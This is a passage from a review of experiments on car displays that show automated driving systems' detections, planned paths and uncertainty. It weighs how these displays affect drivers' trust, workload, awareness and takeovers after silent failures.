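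They then showed 238 other people 6 minutes 45 seconds of real footage with the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. This time the planned path raised trust from 3.41 to 3.71 out of 5. The table compares these results with those from 2022. "No clear effect" means no statistically significant difference.

| Graphics | Workload | Trust | Situation awareness, as people rated their own |
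|---|---|---|---|
| Detections, 2022 | No clear effect | No clear effect | Better understanding alongside a planned path |
| Predictions, 2022 | Higher | No clear effect | More demanding |
| Planned path, 2022 | No clear effect | Lower | No clear effect on its own |
| Predictions, 2023 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Planned path, 2023 | No clear effect | Higher | Better understanding |

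The 2023 footage showed a calmer town, and the predictions covered only vehicles, which may explain why the predictions no longer raised workload. The calmer scene and a simpler line may also have made the planned path more welcome. Trust changed slightly in both studies, by 0.43 and 0.30 of a point, and in opposite directions, so a carmaker could not rely on either study to predict how drivers would respond to its own display.

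One result from 2022 suggests that it is useful to show the car's planned path together with its detections. Adding the path made the reasons for the car's behaviour seem clearer to people when detections were also shown, but less clear when they were not. For example, a path that bends left makes more sense if the display marks the cyclist it avoids.

The path is meant to show what the car will do next, but even where it worked best, the gain in clarity was modest. In the 2023 study, people who saw the path rated the clarity of the car's next action 5.10 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those who did not. Perhaps the car's next action is usually obvious on an ordinary drive, and the path would help more at a junction where the car was about to make a mistake.

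### Explanations at three levels

Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) tested words instead of lines and boxes in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*. They wrote explanations to match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. In one clip, the car stops abruptly and then a pedestrian crosses from behind a bus. The first-level explanation is that the car has detected a running pedestrian, the second adds that the pedestrian intends to cross, and the third adds a 90% risk of hitting the pedestrian.

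The 340 American participants watched six animated scenes of 30 to 45 seconds. Six groups received explanations at one of the three levels, as text alone or as text with a synthetic voice, and a seventh group received none. Avetisyan and colleagues measured awareness with SAGAT, pausing each clip to ask what was in front of the car, what mattered in the scene and what might happen next. SAGAT is a firmer measure than the self-ratings in the Ulm studies.

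All three levels of explanation improved people's scores by a large margin over no explanation. The levels did not differ clearly from one another, so a short message about what the car had detected did about as well as a longer one. The scores may overstate the benefit, because someone who has just read that the car has detected a running pedestrian can answer a question about which road user is there with little awareness of the street.

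The second level produced the most trust, but also a higher workload than the first level or no explanation. If reading were the main burden, the third level should have produced the highest workload, because it contained all the same text and more. Instead, its workload was similar to that of the group with no explanation. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that people at the second level worked harder to interpret the scene. Chance could also have played a part, since a typical group had fewer than 50 people, who completed a single workload questionnaire at the end.

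The wording of the third level may have reduced its appeal. The researchers meant it to describe what would happen if the car did not act, but a viewer could easily take "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" as a forecast of what the car was about to do. People were less satisfied with this longest version when it appeared only as text, and adding a voice improved their satisfaction.

### When a display reduces awareness

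In *Little Road Driving HUD* (2021), Currano and colleagues found that a display can also reduce situation awareness. They showed 298 people two driving scenes online with one of three head-up display conditions, which Colley and colleagues describe as no display, a minimal display and a complex one. Situation awareness was lower in more complex scenes. It was also lower with a head-up display than without one, which the researchers had not expected.

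The researchers measured a display's complexity in several ways, including the number of items it marked, the number of categories and the number of lit pixels. These measures can rank the same displays differently. Ten small boxes around pedestrians may light fewer pixels than one broad path on the road, but they give the driver more things to check. The displays' effects also varied with the participants' driving style and the scene, so the best amount of information for one person may be too much for another.

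These results may be compatible with those of Avetisyan and colleagues. The captions in that study gave one reason for the car's behaviour, whereas people shown the car's full view of the street have to find what matters themselves. Here, as in Foyle and colleagues' flight experiment, everything was on one screen, so refocusing the eyes cannot explain the loss of awareness.

### When higher trust is a benefit

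Researchers often present a rise in trust as a success for the display. This was reasonable in the scenes that Avetisyan and colleagues used, where the car stopped at a green light to let an emergency vehicle pass, or waited a long time for a gap before joining a highway. The car was operating cautiously, but a person who didn't know why it was waiting might have thought it was broken and taken over. An explanation is useful if it prevents that needless and possibly dangerous intervention.

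The same explanation would be harmful if it made a driver equally patient with a car that had stopped for no reason in a fast lane. None of the six scenes tested this. One of the six statements in the trust questionnaire was that the car performed well enough for the participant to do other things. A passenger in a Level 4 car can safely agree with this, but a Level 2 driver who starts to agree is becoming complacent, and that change would count as higher trust on the questionnaire.

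Researchers cannot tell from an average trust score whether a display makes people trust the car in every scene or helps them spot its failures. The figures below are invented for a car that handles 95 of 100 difficult scenes correctly and fails in the other five.

| Trust out of 7 | No display | Reassuring display | Revealing display |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 95 scenes where the car is right | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
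| In the 5 scenes where the car is wrong | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Average over all 100 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The reassuring display gets the higher average trust, although it makes drivers more likely to accept all five failures. This problem gets worse as automation improves, because rarer failures have less effect on the average. Researchers need to report trust separately for scenes where the car is right and scenes where it is wrong.

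The photograph experiment did this, which is its main strength. To complete the test, researchers would also have to make the display wrong in some scenes, for example by showing a safe stop that the car will not make. Well-calibrated participants would then trust the display less when the view through the windshield contradicts it.

The 2023 Ulm study shows how easily favourable ratings can diverge from performance. Several participants were astonished at how good the predictions were. Colley and colleagues report that the same software's three-second forecasts had an average final error of 4.19 on a standard collection of recorded traffic, where errors are measured in metres. An error of that size can put a vehicle's predicted position in the wrong lane. The predictions may have been better on the streets in the video, but participants had no reliable way to know.

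Participants also rated the car's steering and speed control higher when they could see its predictions about other vehicles, although a person had driven the car during filming. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that a real test of calibration would require measuring the automation's ability and comparing cars with different levels of it. Such a test could still use video, with one group watching a car that often misjudges other vehicles and another watching a car that rarely does. A good display would produce a clear difference in trust between the groups.

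### What people do when they only watch

Video is a good way to test whether people understand a graphic before anyone builds it into a car. If many viewers misread a yellow path after a minute of instruction, drivers will probably misread it too. Clips can also show what people prefer and, with an eye tracker, where they look. In a 2020 experiment, Lu, Happee and de Winter tracked the eyes of 32 people as they watched animated clips of the view from the driver's seat, to learn how a hazard affects their awareness of the scene.

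Colley and colleagues defend the method by citing an experiment that compared passengers' experiences of automated driving on a monitor, in a simulator and in a real vehicle. Most of the effects also appeared on the monitor, which is fair support for using video to study how passengers feel. Participants in both Ulm studies only had to imagine sitting in a highly automated car and follow the journey, so they were closer to passengers than to supervisors.

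Video experiments leave out the conditions that make supervision hard. Instructions and attention checks keep participants looking at the screen, and the longest video in these studies lasted less than seven minutes. Such short clips cannot show whether a display would slow or speed up the decline in vigilance that Greenlee and colleagues found over 40 minutes.

Participants also cannot take over the car. A driver who decides to intervene must then find the brake, press it hard enough and perhaps steer around a person. Some people who correctly click "yes" at a desk would hesitate in traffic, especially if braking unnecessarily could cause a rear-end crash.

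How people use these displays over the long term may matter most, but everyone in these experiments was new to the graphics. First impressions of a display can be a poor guide to how people will use it after a year.

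## Simulator experiments in which the car copes or asks for help

Driving simulators let researchers stage hazards that would be too dangerous in real traffic. In these experiments, the car either handled every hazard itself or asked the driver to take over. It never failed without warning, so the studies show how a display affects attention, trust and effort while the automation works as it should.

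### Awareness in clear weather and in fog

In *Catch My Drift*, Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018) tested one of the fullest displays. It outlined possible threats in yellow and direct threats in red. Arrows on the road showed traffic approaching a junction from the side, and when the car had to brake hard, a bar across the road showed where it would stop. Fixed panels showed whether the car was about to accelerate or brake, whether it would give way, and how confident it was.

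The 32 participants, whose average age was 27, took four automated drives of about three minutes each through a simulated city. Children ran into the road, cars pulled out of parking spaces and other drivers ignored red lights. Each person rode with and without the display, in clear weather and in fog that cut visibility to about 50 metres. The researchers paused each drive several times, blacked out the screens and asked, for example, how many pedestrians were in the scene, why the car had slowed and what it would do next.

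| Average result | Clear, no display | Clear, display | Fog, no display | Fog, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Own rating of awareness (1–19) | 10.7 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 13.4 |
| Stress (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |

People with the display answered more questions correctly in fog than people without it did in clear weather. But as with the captions in Avetisyan and colleagues' videos, the scores may overstate the benefit, because the display marked the threats that many of the questions were about. The researchers also did not penalise people for marking harmless objects as threats, because participants disagreed about what counted as a threat.

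Participants felt that the display helped them stay aware in fog, but their test scores did not confirm it. In fog, their rating of their own awareness fell by 2.4 points without the display and by only 0.4 with it, a statistically significant difference. Their test scores fell by 10 percentage points without the display and 5 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

People also seemed to judge their own awareness less accurately when they had the display. Without it, those who rated themselves as more aware tended to score higher, but Lindemann and colleagues found no significant link between the overall ratings and the scores when people used it. In clear weather, those who felt surest that they had perceived everything scored slightly worse. That result deserves little weight on its own, because the researchers calculated 36 correlations and would expect about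 two to look significant by chance. The general pattern is still a reason not to rely on drivers' reports that a display keeps them aware.

With the display, people trusted the car almost as much in fog as in clear weather. This trust was justified in the simulator because the car coped equally well in both. Because Lindemann and colleagues assumed a car that never needs its driver, they treated attentional tunnelling as a minor concern and regarded even a purely subjective feeling of awareness as a possible benefit. Neither judgement applies to Level 2. Participants disagreed about whether the display distracted them from watching the road, and 22% thought it blocked some of their view.

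### Leaving the car in control

A much simpler message may raise trust just as well. Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, put 20 people in a virtual-reality car that braked for a child chasing a ball, a blind person and a dog. Each person took five rides of about three minutes, one without graphics and one with each of these displays:

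- a head-up display with a warning triangle and a short text, such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street"
- an AR display that circled the child in turquoise and showed the same kind of text
- a strip of light below the windshield and side windows that flashed in the child's direction
- a "priority" display that continuously coloured road users according to how much importance the car gave them, and added the text when the car braked.

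All four displays raised average trust, from 3.80 without graphics to between 5.41 and 5.69. Trust did not differ clearly between the displays, so the precise alignment that makes AR difficult to build brought no measurable gain here. Participants ranked the ordinary head-up display first and the AR display second. However, only one hazard appeared at a time, so participants could tell which child the text referred to without a circle, and a crowded pavement would test alignment better.

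Participants also rated, from 1 (me) to 7 (the car), who they would rather have had in control during the crossings. The average was 3.25 without graphics and between 4.65 and 5.15 with them. The car braked correctly every time, so a designer could count the higher ratings as a success, but the experiment didn't test whether people would want control when the car failed to brake.

The same participants rated the car's control of its speed at 4.05 out of 6 without graphics, 4.90 with the head-up display and 5.00 with the AR display, although the car drove identically each time. With the displays, they learned something about what the car intended and credited it with better driving. The instructions may have added to the effect, since participants were told before one of the rides that there would be no visualisation in critical situations.

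The timing would not suit a supervisor either. The messages appeared 17 metres before the crossing. On the earlier dry-road assumptions, that is about the last point at which a driver could start responding and still stop from 30 km/h. From 50 km/h, the driver would have to start 18 metres earlier. The messages explained the car's braking to a passenger. If a message had failed to appear, a supervisor would have learned of the problem too late to stop.

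Trust also depends on when researchers ask about it. For *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues seated 30 people in a Volkswagen parked in a garage and projected film of city driving onto the wall in front. A sheet of acrylic glass on the bonnet served as a head-up display. On one seven-minute drive it showed a miniature world with the surrounding traffic, much like Tesla's screen at the time. On another it showed a cartoon chauffeur who looked towards nearby objects and traffic lights, and on a third it showed only the car's turn indicators.

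Right after each drive, people rated their trust at 2.9 out of 4 with the miniature world, 2.7 with the chauffeur and 2.4 with the indicators, but these differences were not statistically significant. When participants compared all three at the end, the miniature world came out clearly ahead of the other two, and the chauffeur ahead of the indicators. Haeuslschmid and colleagues think that people reflected more once they had seen every version. That may be so, but a car owner has only one display and nothing to compare it with, so the ratings after each drive are probably the better guide to trust on the road.

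Participants differed more than the averages show. Eighteen of the 30 wanted the miniature world in their own car, but two wanted no display at all, and some said they felt safer without one. Participants also judged the autopilot's character from the driving, which a member of the research team had done by hand. Some thought its caution showed that the autopilot was unsure of itself, while a few found the same driving aggressive.

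### Showing that the car is unsure

The displays described so far mostly showed what the car had detected. Another line of research studies displays that show how uncertain the car is, so that drivers can pay more attention when they may be needed. This research goes back largely to two simulator experiments from 2013, which Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues describe in *Automation Transparency* as the basis for their own.

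Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed a schematic uncertain face on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear. Drivers who saw it kept a larger safety margin, measured as the time left before a collision, and trusted the automation more. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars to show how well the car could cope. Drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than those who didn't, but took over faster when they had to. They also trusted the car less, which Helldin and colleagues interpreted as better-calibrated trust.

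The two displays may have moved trust in opposite directions because they gave different impressions of the car during ordinary driving. A face that appears only in unclear situations implies that all is well the rest of the time, whereas a row of bars is a constant reminder that the car's ability has limits.

Looking away for longer is reasonable only if the bars usually fall before the car fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver without bars watches the road half the time, while a driver with bars watches 30% of the time when they show high confidence and 90% when they show low confidence. If the bars fall before half of all failures, the driver with bars is watching at the start of 60% of them, up from 50% without bars. If they fall before only one failure in ten, the figure drops to 36%. With these figures, the bars help only if they fall before more than one failure in three.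 An uncertainty display can therefore make a driver safer in one car and less safe in another, depending on how often each car fails while the display still shows high confidence.

Kunze and colleagues displayed the car's uncertainty as a heartbeat on the instrument panel, with a number beside it. The heartbeat rose from 50 beats a minute in clear weather to 140 in thick fog, and the screen turned red for half a second at each increase. Thirty-four people, half with the heartbeat and half without, supervised a 20-minute motorway drive at 70 mph. During the drive they also searched for targets on a tablet mounted on the centre console. Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car signalled them to take over because a stopped vehicle was seven seconds ahead.

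| Measure | With heartbeat | Without | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s | Yes |
| Hardest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | Yes |
| Time from request to first action | 2.1 s | 2.4 s | No |

Drivers with the heartbeat did not react reliably faster, but they avoided the stopped vehicle by a wider margin and steered less violently. The request came seven seconds before they would reach the vehicle, which is about 219 metres at 70 mph. Visibility was only 91 metres, so nobody could see the vehicle yet, but the heartbeat had already led people to watch the road. In the 40 seconds before the request, the share of their attention on the road was 22 percentage points higher than in the clear stretch before that. They also answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the researchers froze the simulation mid-drive.

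The group without the heartbeat saw the same fog through the windshield, but their trust did not fall as it thickened, and they did not shift their attention from the tablet to the road. Drivers apparently do not realize on their own that fog impairs a car's sensors, even when researchers have warned them that the system can fail. The Munich experiment had the opposite result, as its display kept trust nearly level in fog. That display included a confidence bar, but its outlines and arrows, which kept marking hazards correctly, probably influenced drivers more.

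The experiment tested the heartbeat display under ideal conditions. The heartbeat's rate followed the fog exactly, and fog was the only source of uncertainty. A real car's estimate of its uncertainty would also vary with worn lane markings, unusual vehicles and low sun, and would sometimes stay low when it should rise. Participants had also just completed 30 to 40 minutes of practice that included several emergencies, so they had good reason to take a fast heartbeat seriously.

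Even so, the display took up a good deal of attention. Before the request, drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at it. Even in clear weather, they completed fewer searches on the tablet than the other group, and they disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can read out of the corner of the eye. In related 2018 work on AR cues, the same team found changes of hue particularly effective for conveying urgency.

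Moving the information to a head-up display reintroduces the risk of distracting the driver. *Investigating the Influence of Gaze- and Context-Adaptive Head-up Displays on Take-Over Requests* (2022) extends this concern to the moment when the driver has to take over.

### Interrupting what the driver is watching

In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) tried such a peripheral display with 215 people, far more than in the other simulator studies. Participants sat in a real car body surrounded by film of a 14-minute drive through their own city, from the centre along a highway to the suburbs. The car was at Level 3, so they could watch short documentaries, which appeared half-transparent on a simulated head-up display. They also had to press a button whenever they spotted a certain roadside sign.

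One group saw only the documentaries. A second also saw bars on either side of the picture, and these bars grew and changed from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, the words "check environment" replaced the picture whenever uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. A fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

| Group | Average time looking at the video area | Share of a 14-minute drive |
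|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 56% |
| Bars | 512 s | 61% |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 45% |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 42% |

People in both groups with interruptions spent significantly less time looking at the video area than people who had only the video. Some reduction was inevitable because the picture disappeared at times, but the difference remained when the researchers counted only the periods in which the video was playing for everyone. After an interruption, people kept glancing between the video and the road for a while.

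The bars alone did not draw people's eyes to the road. The group with only bars spent 39 seconds longer looking at the video area than the group without bars, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Near the end of the drive, a pedestrian walked towards the kerb without looking at the car. The people who had been interrupted looked at the road, and those who also had bars did so sooner. The other two groups mostly kept looking at the film.

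Several differences may explain why the heartbeat changed behaviour and the coloured bars did not. The heartbeat rose a few times in 20 minutes, with a red flash, for a reason people could see outside. The bars rose and fell erratically throughout an ordinary city drive in which the car coped with everything, so people could soon learn to ignore them. A documentary is also more absorbing than a search task. Or the bars may have reassured people, whenever they were green, that it was safe to keep watching.

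The bars showed an estimate of which moments looked difficult, rather than a car's own uncertainty. Gerber and colleagues had asked 18 experts to watch the film and rate its difficulty from moment to moment. Only eight of them judged the difficulty for a machine, while the rest rated how stable the traffic was or how hard the decisions would be for a person. A real system might have been confident in some of the moments they rated as difficult and uncertain on an empty street.

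Interruptions are promising for Level 3, where the car can control what appears on its own screens. They would not help if the driver were using a handheld phone, and a Level 2 driver should not be watching a film at all. The gaze times also do not show whether people noticed more or would have taken over better.

### Three days with a personal display

Nearly everyone in these experiments used a display for less than half an hour. The 2026 study in which software searched for each person's best settings was unusual in following 74 people for three days. It ran online, with a simulated drive on participants' own computers. A few people saw no graphics. For the others, Colley and colleagues either kept the first day's design or let the software update it once a day from the latest ratings.

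People whose displays kept changing liked them more each day. Their average rating for usefulness rose from 5.9 to 6.6 out of 7, and for trust from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5. In the other group, whose displays stayed the same, ratings for usefulness and visual appeal fell.

The evidence that the updates raised trust is weaker than it looks. The group with updates gave significantly higher trust ratings averaged over the three days, but that average includes the first day, before the updates began. If the updates were responsible, the gap between the groups should have widened once they began. It clearly widened for usefulness, appeal, perceived safety and mental effort, but the change was not statistically significant for trust or for how predictable the car seemed.

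The software is also unlikely to have found much better settings so quickly, because after the first day it had to adjust 16 settings from one new set of ratings a day. Part of the improvement may come from novelty, since mental effort and perceived safety improved mostly between the first and second days and then levelled off. Colley and colleagues attribute some of the gains to novelty and practice.

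Starting from expert knowledge did not improve the final ratings. Searches that began with a design by eight specialists, or with the user's own design, needed fewer rounds, but only the search that began from random settings ended with clearly higher trust than the experts' design alone. Specialists in car displays evidently cannot predict very well what a particular person will like.

A display that changes overnight can mislead a supervisor in a way that none of these ratings measure. If an update turns off the tint on detected road users, an untinted pedestrian no longer suggests that the car has missed someone, but a driver who learned the old rule will still think it has. Even a change in the tint's transparency could lead a driver to mistake a faint marking for a missing one. The researchers also warn that updates could cause problems once a driver is used to a layout, and note that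 safety rules might require a standard design. A reasonable compromise would be to let drivers adjust size and brightness within limits but keep the meaning of each graphic, and of its absence, fixed.

### Why the workload results differ

Taken at face value, these experiments disagree about whether displays make supervision more tiring.

| Study | What people had to read | What else they had to do | Result |
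|---|---|---|---|
| Kunze and colleagues | A heartbeat that could change at any time | Search for targets on a tablet | More effort than without it |
| Colley and colleagues (2021), head-up display | A short text at each crossing | Nothing | No clear difference from no graphics |
| Colley and colleagues (2021), priority display | Colours on road users throughout, plus the text | Nothing | More demanding than the head-up display |
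| Colley and colleagues (2026) | Personal settings | Nothing | Less mental effort after the first day |
| Lindemann and colleagues | Outlines, arrows and panels | Answer questions during pauses | Less stress; workload not measured |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much effort the displays took to understand. In the virtual-reality study, mental demand averaged 3.85 out of 20 with the head-up text, 5.35 without graphics and 6.80 with the priority colours. The text appeared only when the car braked, and it explained the braking. The colours were always visible, and people had to remember which level of importance each one stood for. In the 2022 video experiment, plain colours for different kinds of road user had no clear effect on workload, which suggests that the amount of colour matters less than the effort of interpreting it.

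Any display is more of a burden when the supervisor has a second task. Participants who saw the heartbeat display were already dividing their attention between a tablet and the road, so each look at the instrument panel took time from one or the other, whereas passengers in the virtual-reality study had time to spare. Traffic probably has a similar effect, as the two Ulm video experiments suggested, and the virtual-reality study staged only three hazards per ride.

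The studies also measured workload differently. Kunze and colleagues analysed each item of their workload questionnaire separately and found a difference between the groups only in effort, with no clear change in mental demand or frustration. With six items, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one will look significant by accident, but the difference in effort was strong enough (p < 0.001) to survive a correction for this. If they had measured only mental demand, as both Colley studies did, they could have reported that the heartbeat added no workload.

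Stress also differs from workload, since a person can feel calm while working hard to follow a busy display, or tense with almost nothing to do. The Munich participants were calmer with the display, but Lindemann and colleagues left out the standard workload questionnaire because most of its items did not suit someone who only observes.

Practice also explains part of the variation. In the three-day study, mental effort fell after the first day whether people's display kept changing or stayed the same. Single-session experiments may therefore overstate how tiring a display will be for its owner. The heartbeat is less likely to become easy with practice, because its users complained about having to check it, and they would still have to check it after a year.

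## Simulator experiments in which the car fails without warning

Few researchers have staged silent failures in a simulator, and fewer have given drivers a display that could reveal them. These experiments are especially useful because they measure how well people catch errors, not only how they feel about the car.

### Catching failures without a display

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) discusses an experiment with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The 49 participants followed a van at 100 km/h, and the system silently failed twice. When drivers expected the system to slow for a braking vehicle and it did not, they took longer to brake than when braking was their own job. Afterwards, 27 said they first noticed a problem because the car did not brake as they expected, 12 said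 it was because they had come too close to the van, and nine had never realised that the system had failed.

Mole and colleagues offer two likely explanations. A supervisor may take in signs of danger more slowly than a driver does, or may discount them because the car usually deals with the danger. If supervisors are discounting the signs, a display of the car's planned path should help, since a path that shows no braking gives them no reason to wait for the car to respond.

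Mole and colleagues studied steering failures. Twenty people aged 20 to 32 supervised a simulated car on a tight bend at 29 km/h, in trials of 15 seconds. In every trial the car began to drift, sometimes almost imperceptibly and sometimes fast enough to leave the road in about two seconds. Participants took over in about 86% of trials, and the car left the road in only 0.25%. The gentlest drifts would not have taken it off the road within 15 seconds even if nobody had taken over.

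Drivers took over later when they had more time. In the researchers' statistical model, they take over after about 0.95 seconds on average if the car would leave the road in two seconds, and after about 4.8 seconds if it would leave in eight. Each driver's response times also varied more from one failure to the next than the averages varied between drivers, so a driver who has caught one failure could still be too slow for the next.

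The researchers regard these results as close to a best case, because participants expected failures, had no traffic to deal with and mostly looked ahead. Earlier research suggests that people respond about a second later to a takeover request they don't expect. With that extra second, the model predicts that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures where it stopped turning on a typical bend at 60 or 70 mph.

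Supervisors also do worse when they have a non-driving-related task (NDRT) to do. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns after silent automation failures*, staged 12 steering failures for each of 30 drivers on a simulated motorway. On one drive, participants read words aloud from roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. On the other, they also searched for arrows on a touchscreen. They eventually caught every failure on both drives, but with the touchscreen task they took longer and left their lane more often. A dashboard icon changed when the automation switched off, so the failures were not completely silent, and the instructions had told participants that failures would occur.

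A driver can miss a failure even while looking at the road. In *Assessment and Support of Error Recognition in Automated Driving*, Spießl (2011) had people supervise a simulated car that changed lanes at road signs and sometimes chose the wrong lane or failed to move. They noticed these errors up to 0.8 seconds sooner when they could feel the steering wheel turn, but they still missed some, most often during a phone conversation. The conversation didn't require them to look away from the road, and they rated it the easiest of their extra tasks.

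### A path that shows the car drifting

Spießl, who did this research at BMW, then tested an early planned-path display designed to expose steering errors. The "Magic Carpet" was a coloured strip, as wide as the car, covering the road the car would travel in the next three seconds. One group of 24 people saw it on the simulated road, as if through an AR head-up display. Another 24 saw it drawn over live video of the road on a small screen in the centre console, and a third group of 23 saw no path.

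Each participant supervised a 32-minute drive on a country road at 60 km/h, with at least one hand resting on the wheel. Seven times, always in a bend, the car miscalculated the position of its lane and drifted towards oncoming traffic. The car crossed the edge of its lane when it was 0.98 metres off centre. Nobody had told the participants what a failure would look like.

| Result | No path | Path on console screen | Path on the road |
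|---|---|---|---|
| First failure: corrected before the car left its lane | 17% | 29% | 83% |
| First failure: average distance off centre when the driver took over | 1.29 m | 1.21 m | 0.69 m |
| Later failures: the same distance | 0.99 m | 0.90 m | 0.55 m |
| Needless interventions per person | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Trust in automated systems (1–5) | 2.96 | 2.88 | 3.25 |

At the first failure, 20 of the 24 people who had the path on the road corrected the car in time, compared with 4 of the 23 who had no path. Both groups intervened needlessly about equally often, so the people with the path were not simply quicker to grab the wheel. The small differences in trust could easily be due to chance.

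The path worked because it made a small drift look bigger. In Spießl's simulation, the drift grew with the square of the distance travelled. By that formula, when the car was 20 centimetres off centre, the far end of the path, 50 metres ahead, was 68 centimetres off. A driver could see the path sliding towards the oncoming lane before the car had moved far enough to cause alarm.

The console screen helped only some people. One participant looked at it for less than 1% of the drive and another for 67%. Those who glanced at it during a failure let the car drift less than people who were shown no path, but more than people who saw the path on the road. They chose whether to look, so they may have been more attentive supervisors to begin with. The group with the screen spent only 63% of the drive looking at the road ahead, compared with about 82% in each of the other groups.

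A path displayed on the road helps less when the driver is looking elsewhere. When participants had to enter a destination into the navigation system during a left-hand bend, 15 of the 24 with the path corrected the car before it left its lane, compared with 23 of 24 in left-hand bends with no extra task. Without a path, only 3 of 23 did so.

The simulator's perfect alignment would be hard to match in a real car. An error of one degree in the car's measured heading would move the far end of the displayed path further sideways than a 20-centimetre drift did. The driver might see a failure where there was none, or miss a real one because the measurement error cancelled out the drift.

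The failures also suited the display unusually well, because the lane markings showed where the car should go and drivers could see when its displayed path was wrong. If a car misses a red light, the display shows the same path straight through the junction as it would at a green one, so the driver can recognise the error only by comparing the path with the light.

Seven failures in 32 minutes also kept participants alert, and their performance improved during the drive. Spießl acknowledges that so many failures would be unacceptable in a car on the road, and recommends paying most attention to the first one, where the path's advantage was also clearest.

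Later researchers have reported similar benefits. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which projecting the planned path on the windshield improved takeovers when the car failed without warning, and another in which AR head-up displays helped drivers during malfunctions. They considered the hazards in those studies too simple, and set out to test displays of what the car detects as well as its planned path.

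### Boxes, a path or both

Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Hybrid Eyes*, recruited 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 who were already familiar with driver-assistance systems. Each driver used one of four displays, with 12 drivers per display, half driving by day and half by night.

| Display | While the car drove correctly | During a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | No graphics | No graphics |
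| Detections | Labelled boxes around pedestrians, vehicles, obstacles, lights and signs | No box around the hazard |
| Planned path | A green line for the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded area for stopping | The line ran into the hazard |
| Both | Boxes and line | A missing box, a line into the hazard, or both |

Each driver experienced six failures on one drive around a simulated town. Three hazards were in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. The other three, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car, were hidden at first. Drivers had around 10 seconds from the first visible clue to the collision.

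People who saw only the detection boxes felt most aware of the situation. On a questionnaire with scores up to 7, they rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than people with no display and 0.45 points higher than people who saw both the boxes and the path. Adding the path seems to have removed much of the boxes' benefit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display was too busy, although they had designed it to let people notice when the path ran into something without a box.

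The path raised trust instead. People who saw only the path rated their trust 15.5 points higher than people with no display, and people who saw both the path and the boxes rated it 20.8 points higher. Individual ratings ranged from 0 to 91. The boxes alone made no clear difference to trust.

This increase is troubling because participants rated their trust just after each event in which the car failed to deal with a hazard. They may have been judging the minutes of good driving between events, or giving the car credit for showing its mistake. But all four groups supervised the same car, so it was no safer for those who were shown a path.

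Drivers took over in 85.5% of the failures analysed. No display had a statistically significant direct effect on the takeover rate, and the article's main results do not give a separate rate for each display. Wang and colleagues found only an indirect benefit, in that the displays raised awareness and people who reported more awareness were more likely to take over.

### Did greater awareness help people take over?

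The indirect effect is the estimate of how much a display raised awareness multiplied by the estimate of how strongly awareness was associated with taking over. For detections, these estimates were 0.84 and 0.512, which gives an indirect effect of 0.43. The direct effect is the difference that remains between people with and without the display after the model accounts for awareness. Adding the direct and indirect effects gives an estimate of the display's overall effect on takeovers, on a statistical scale with no everyday unit.

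| Display, compared with none | Through awareness | Direct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | About 0 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

Showing the planned path appeared to help people take over by improving their awareness, but a negative direct effect almost exactly cancelled this benefit. On these estimates, people shown the path took over no more readily than people shown nothing. The direct effects are very uncertain, so the path's true effect could be helpful or harmful. A significant indirect effect is not evidence that more people caught the failures.

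The displays rank differently in the estimates for how early people took over. The same sum is largest for the combined display, at 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the display of detections and 0.28 for the display of the path, even though the combined display raised awareness least. If displays helped mainly by raising awareness, the two rankings should have been more alike.

Participants also rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Someone who has just braked for a pedestrian has more reason to report having been aware of the situation than someone who failed to brake. The safety ratings suggest that the outcome did affect people's answers. People who felt safer were more likely to have taken over, probably because braking in time made them feel safe, since feeling safe is an unlikely reason to brake. Wang and colleagues warn that knowing the outcome can influence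 such ratings.

This problem casts more doubt on the link between awareness and takeovers than on the link between displays and awareness. People who saw the boxes did not clearly take over more often, so successful takeovers alone are unlikely to explain why they felt more aware. The boxes may have helped them follow the scene, or just made them feel that they could.

Because the groups were small, the researchers calculated that the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between displays, so it could have missed an important benefit or harm. The analysis covers only 218 failures, although 48 people with six each should have produced 288. The article doesn't explain why 70 are missing.

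The definition of success was also generous. Pressing the brake beyond 10% of its travel or turning the wheel more than 10 degrees counted as a takeover if it came before the collision. The simulation then skipped ahead as if the driver had avoided the hazard. On average, people acted 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 15 metres in that time, which is barely enough to stop even with immediate hard braking. Many of the later takeovers would probably have ended in a crash unless the driver steered around the hazard.

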